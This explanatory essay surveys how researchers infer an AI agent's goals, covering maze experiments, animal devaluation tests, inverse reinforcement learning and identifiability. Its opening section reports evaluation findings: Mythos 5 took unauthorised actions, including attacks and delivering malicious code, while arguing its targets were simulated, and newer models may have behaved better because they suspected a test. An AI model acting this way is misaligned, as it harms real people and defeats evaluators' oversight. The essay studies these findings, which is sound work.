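Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish its task. They identified 15 types of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the person was real, all supporting the view that the person was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. Training may have rewarded this habit, but the researchers didn't have the information about training they needed to check.

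Six of the seven models in the main comparison attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the question was just whether the person was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their actions. The evidence that a model acts against its own judgement therefore depends partly on what the model is asked.

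Anthropic's parallel investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. It notes that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

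Comparing model versions in UK AISI's data can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of suspecting a test, because the two changed together. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of episodes, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of episodes, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

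A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that suspects its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. In 89% of episodes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said that the results of its actions were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Varying only how realistic a scenario looks would change both kinds of suspicion at once, much as replacing yellow with red or green changed more than one feature for the maze agents. An experimenter could begin to separate the two by telling some models that the targets are simulated and others that the exercise tests whether they respect its limits.

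## From a controlling feature to a goal

Suppose a suite and its follow-ups show that the maze agent goes to the spot when a lamp is there, and that the other four features hardly matter. The lamp could control the agent in several ways. It may be a *cue* that triggers a fixed reaction, such as walking towards bright patches. It may be a *means* to something else, for example if standing beside a lamp charges the agent's battery. Or being beside a lit lamp may be the *end*, the outcome the agent pursues.

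*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that the usual methods for learning people's goals from their choices don't separate means from ends. It gives a simple example in which an AI agent that confuses the two produces very bad outcomes.

### Cue, means or end

Psychologists face the same problem with animals. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes their two standard tests. In *contingency degradation*, the animal starts getting the reward whether or not it acts. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the reward less attractive, often by letting the animal have as much of it as it wants. An animal that acts to get the reward should act less in both cases.

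In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for instance, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each test they had 45 minutes' access to either that flavour or another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes a test by Hershberger in which a food bowl moved away from hungry chicks at twice the speed they ran towards it, and moved closer at twice the speed they ran away. The chicks therefore had to learn to run away from the food in order to eat.

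Similar changes to the maze can separate the three explanations. Suppose the agent's picture includes a gauge showing its battery level:

| Change to the maze | Lamp is a cue | Lamp is a means to charge | Lamp is the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, battery low | goes to the lamp | goes to the lamp | goes to the lamp |
| action made useless: battery stays full | goes to the lamp | no preference | goes to the lamp |
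| link cut: only a marked plate at the exit charges | goes to the lamp | goes to the exit | goes to the lamp |
| usual route blocked: lamp visible through a window, path leads away from it first | stays at the window | takes the path | takes the path |

Testing with a full battery and with the window is enough to tell the explanations apart, because each predicts a different pair of results. Suppose the agent goes to the lamp in 95% of episodes with a low battery and 94% with a full one, so charging is not the reason. In the maze with the window, it reaches the lamp in 10% of episodes and stays at the window in 85%. This suggests that the agent is following a cue, provided it can walk the path to the lamp. To check, the experimenter bricks up the window and makes the lamp visible from the path. If the agent then reaches the lamp in 90% of episodes, it can walk the path.

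One other explanation has not been ruled out. An agent that wants to be beside the lamp but plans only two steps ahead would also stay at the window, since every step along the path seems to take it further from the lamp.

In animal research, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits if the devaluation is too weak. A battery that drains noticeably during the walk would weaken it in this way. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, add that insensitivity to devaluation doesn't establish a habit without a separate test of whether the stimulus controls the response. In the table, the full battery leaves both the cue and the end as possibilities, and only the window distinguishes between them.

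An animal learns during the test that its action no longer works, but a trained AI agent's network usually stays fixed. If nothing the agent sees or remembers shows that the lamp has stopped charging, it will go to the lamp whatever its goal is. The same doubt applies to the language models that hardly reacted to whether an action would work.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that had to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 episodes. When the door was removed, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model therefore treated the key mostly as a means of reaching the goal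 square, but also had some tendency to pursue it for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

The model also chose between two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and picked up the key in 67% of episodes. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model takes the same path when there is no key.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

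*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Methods usually assign a reward to each state, such as a square of the maze, and assume the agent acts optimally. The agent's action in each state must then lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and every reward function that satisfies all of them remains possible.

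One environment usually leaves many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y somewhat less and pass through y when that costs nothing. New walls can settle this. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, and the agent now settles at y, 4 steps away, instead of x, 11 steps away. Then

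0.8⁴ × y ≥ 0.8¹¹ × x, so y ≥ 0.8⁷ × x = 0.21x

The answer depends on how the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.8, y would have to be worth at least 0.70x.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a reward function may remain unknown. The first is that some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no choice. Experiments also cannot exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, since an agent with no preferences might do anything. The second reason is that there are too few environments, which the experimenter can fix.

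An experimenter who can freely choose what each action does needs few environments to identify an agent's goal. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once to find which states it ranks best and worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and about 20 are enough to place 100 states to within 0.01. But the experimenter needs to see what the agent would do in every state of each environment, and few real simulators allow arbitrary gambles.

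In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. A greedy algorithm chose each new maze to eliminate as many reward functions as possible even if the agent's response was the least informative. After 25 mazes, the algorithm's largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods and more than 5 for the best single maze. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as a reward of 1, so the random mazes could not reliably show which squares had that reward.

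Layout matters even when the kinds of square stay the same. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids. A reward learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

### Choosing environments by regret

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which their current beliefs about the reward would perform worst. They start with a probability for each possible reward function. The *Bayesian regret* of a policy in an environment is its regret there, the shortfall from the best possible reward, averaged over those probabilities. For each environment they find the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, and then they pick the environment where this lowest value is highest:

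next environment = the T that maximises [the minimum over policies π of the Bayesian regret of π in T]

Suppose the agent is equally likely to want only lamps or only coins, and reaching the right one is worth 1. If the lamp and the coin are in the same place, the same policy is best either way and the regret is 0. If they are in different places and there is time to reach only one, any choice is wrong half the time and the regret is 0.5. If neither is reachable, the regret is 0 because knowing the reward wouldn't help. The rule therefore selects the maze where the agent must choose, and avoids mazes where it can reach neither object. After watching the agent there, the experimenter updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

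Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. They could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and they saw an expert take two paths in each maze. After three mazes, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all three, partly because some of the mazes were unsolvable.

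Results on harder control tasks were mixed. The table gives performance in environments where the expert never acted, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the expert:

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment | Copying actions, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 |
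| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots, random environments worked as well as chosen ones, so the improvement over a single environment came from variety. Choosing the environments clearly helped in the maze and probably helped on Swimmer. On Swimmer, though, copying the expert's actions did far better than inferring its reward.

### A model of planning or a list of features

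Inverse reinforcement learning and factorial screening make different assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues needed a model of how the expert plans, though they didn't need to guess where the goals were. They assumed that the expert is *noisily optimal*, meaning that the better an action is for the expert, the more likely the expert is to choose it. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most work in the field also assumes that the agent discounts the future exponentially and is neutral about risk.

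A factorial suite requires no model of planning, because a main effect is a difference between average responses. It does require a list of features, but it can separate properties that a reward for each square cannot. The goal squares in the maze with lava never moved, so the experiment could not show whether the expert wanted green squares or those three locations. An experimenter can combine the two approaches by defining the reward as a weighted sum of features and fitting the weights, but this again requires assumptions about planning.

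Those assumptions matter even when the environments are well chosen. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which two environments identify a reward up to a constant if the experts act optimally. It then describes a case that meets this condition, but where both experts are also nearly optimal for the negative of their true reward.

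### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour doesn't identify an agent's reward if we assume nothing about how well the agent plans. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, since such a planner can produce the behaviour seen there too.

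The usual response would be to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails as well. For the agent that goes to lamps, these explanations all fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| likes lamps | chooses what serves its reward |
| dislikes lamps | chooses what defeats its reward |
| likes nothing | follows fixed rules that lead to lamps |
| likes doing whatever its rules prescribe | takes the most rewarding action at each step |

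The explanation in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two can be specified with little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated than these, because it also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes. They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about which goals and ways of pursuing them are reasonable, and that we cannot get these assumptions from behaviour.

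One reply is to make such assumptions as weak as possible. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. That alone doesn't rule out the self-defeating lamp-hater, so they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that its reward is known in some tasks. They then train a neural network to imitate the planner. This gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy worsened the estimates much more than the method improved them.

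Irrational behaviour can also be informative if we know what form it takes. In a grid world in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent always heads for the larger of two rewards and so reveals little about the smaller one. A short-sighted agent goes for the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a universe that starts empty, with a law that lists everything that ever happens, would fit all the evidence. Yet most people wouldn't conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the simplest way to predict behaviour may not involve a planner and a reward at all.

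All four explanations in the table predict the same behaviour, so a tester who only wants to predict what this agent will do doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters if a developer improves the agent's planning, because an agent that likes lamps would then reach them more reliably, while one that dislikes them would start to avoid them. We can usually dismiss the possibility that the agent dislikes lamps because we know something about how it was made, and training that rewards success is unlikely to produce a planner that reliably defeats its own goals.

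Short-sightedness is much more plausible than self-defeat, so the agent at the window is worth testing again. The experimenter can shorten the path to the lamp to two steps. An agent that wants the lamp but plans only two steps ahead will then take the path, while one that walks towards light will stay at the window.

### How far a result extends

Even a correct account of an agent's goal may not predict its behaviour in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that acts optimally and knows exactly what its actions do in its training environment. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect the second treatment to be anything from 0.4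 worse to 0.8 better than the first for these new patients. Its earlier behaviour is consistent with the whole range, because different beliefs about cause and effect would have led to the same choices. In other cases, earlier behaviour does rule out some decisions, and this is more likely if the new setting was common in training.

A factorial suite has a similar limit. Testing two levels shows only how the agent's behavior differs with and without a lamp, not whether the agent would prefer a brighter lamp or would give up a coin for ten lamps but not for one. An intermediate level can show whether the response rises steadily, but gives no evidence about levels outside the tested range. New scenarios and retrained copies need their own tests, since the effect of a goal conflict on language models depended strongly on the scenario, and changing only the random seed changed what some of the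 maze agents pursued.

### Is a pattern of effects a goal?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs anything more than stable behaviour to have a goal. On one view, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts what it does. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. On this view, an agent has the goal of reaching lamps if it goes to them across varied environments, takes detours to reach them and stops when they are out of reach.

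Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that such descriptions are useful but deny that they measure anything objective. They think a good prediction shows only that a model fits the system. When a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be that piece or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. A factorial suite can test each of these distinctions by making it a factor, but there is always another distinction to test, so the goal it identifies is only as specific as its list of features.

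The other view is that a goal must also be something inside the agent that guides its actions. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour isn't enough, because an agent may fail through lack of ability, or behave well in a test because this serves a different goal. They trained a small network to decode the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture rather than the lack of a goal. Some of these matches would happen by chance, though, since there are only four possible moves. They could change the model's choices through its internal activity only by altering every layer at once, so they haven't established that the decoded picture guides the behaviour.

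The two views make the same predictions within the tested environments, but their predictions differ when the agent has a reason to behave differently in tests or becomes a better planner. Tests of the present agent can't fully determine which view is right in either case. It is therefore best to report what the agent did before attributing a goal to it. "It goes to lit lamps at any battery level, but not when it must first walk away from them" gives a developer more information than "it wants lamps".
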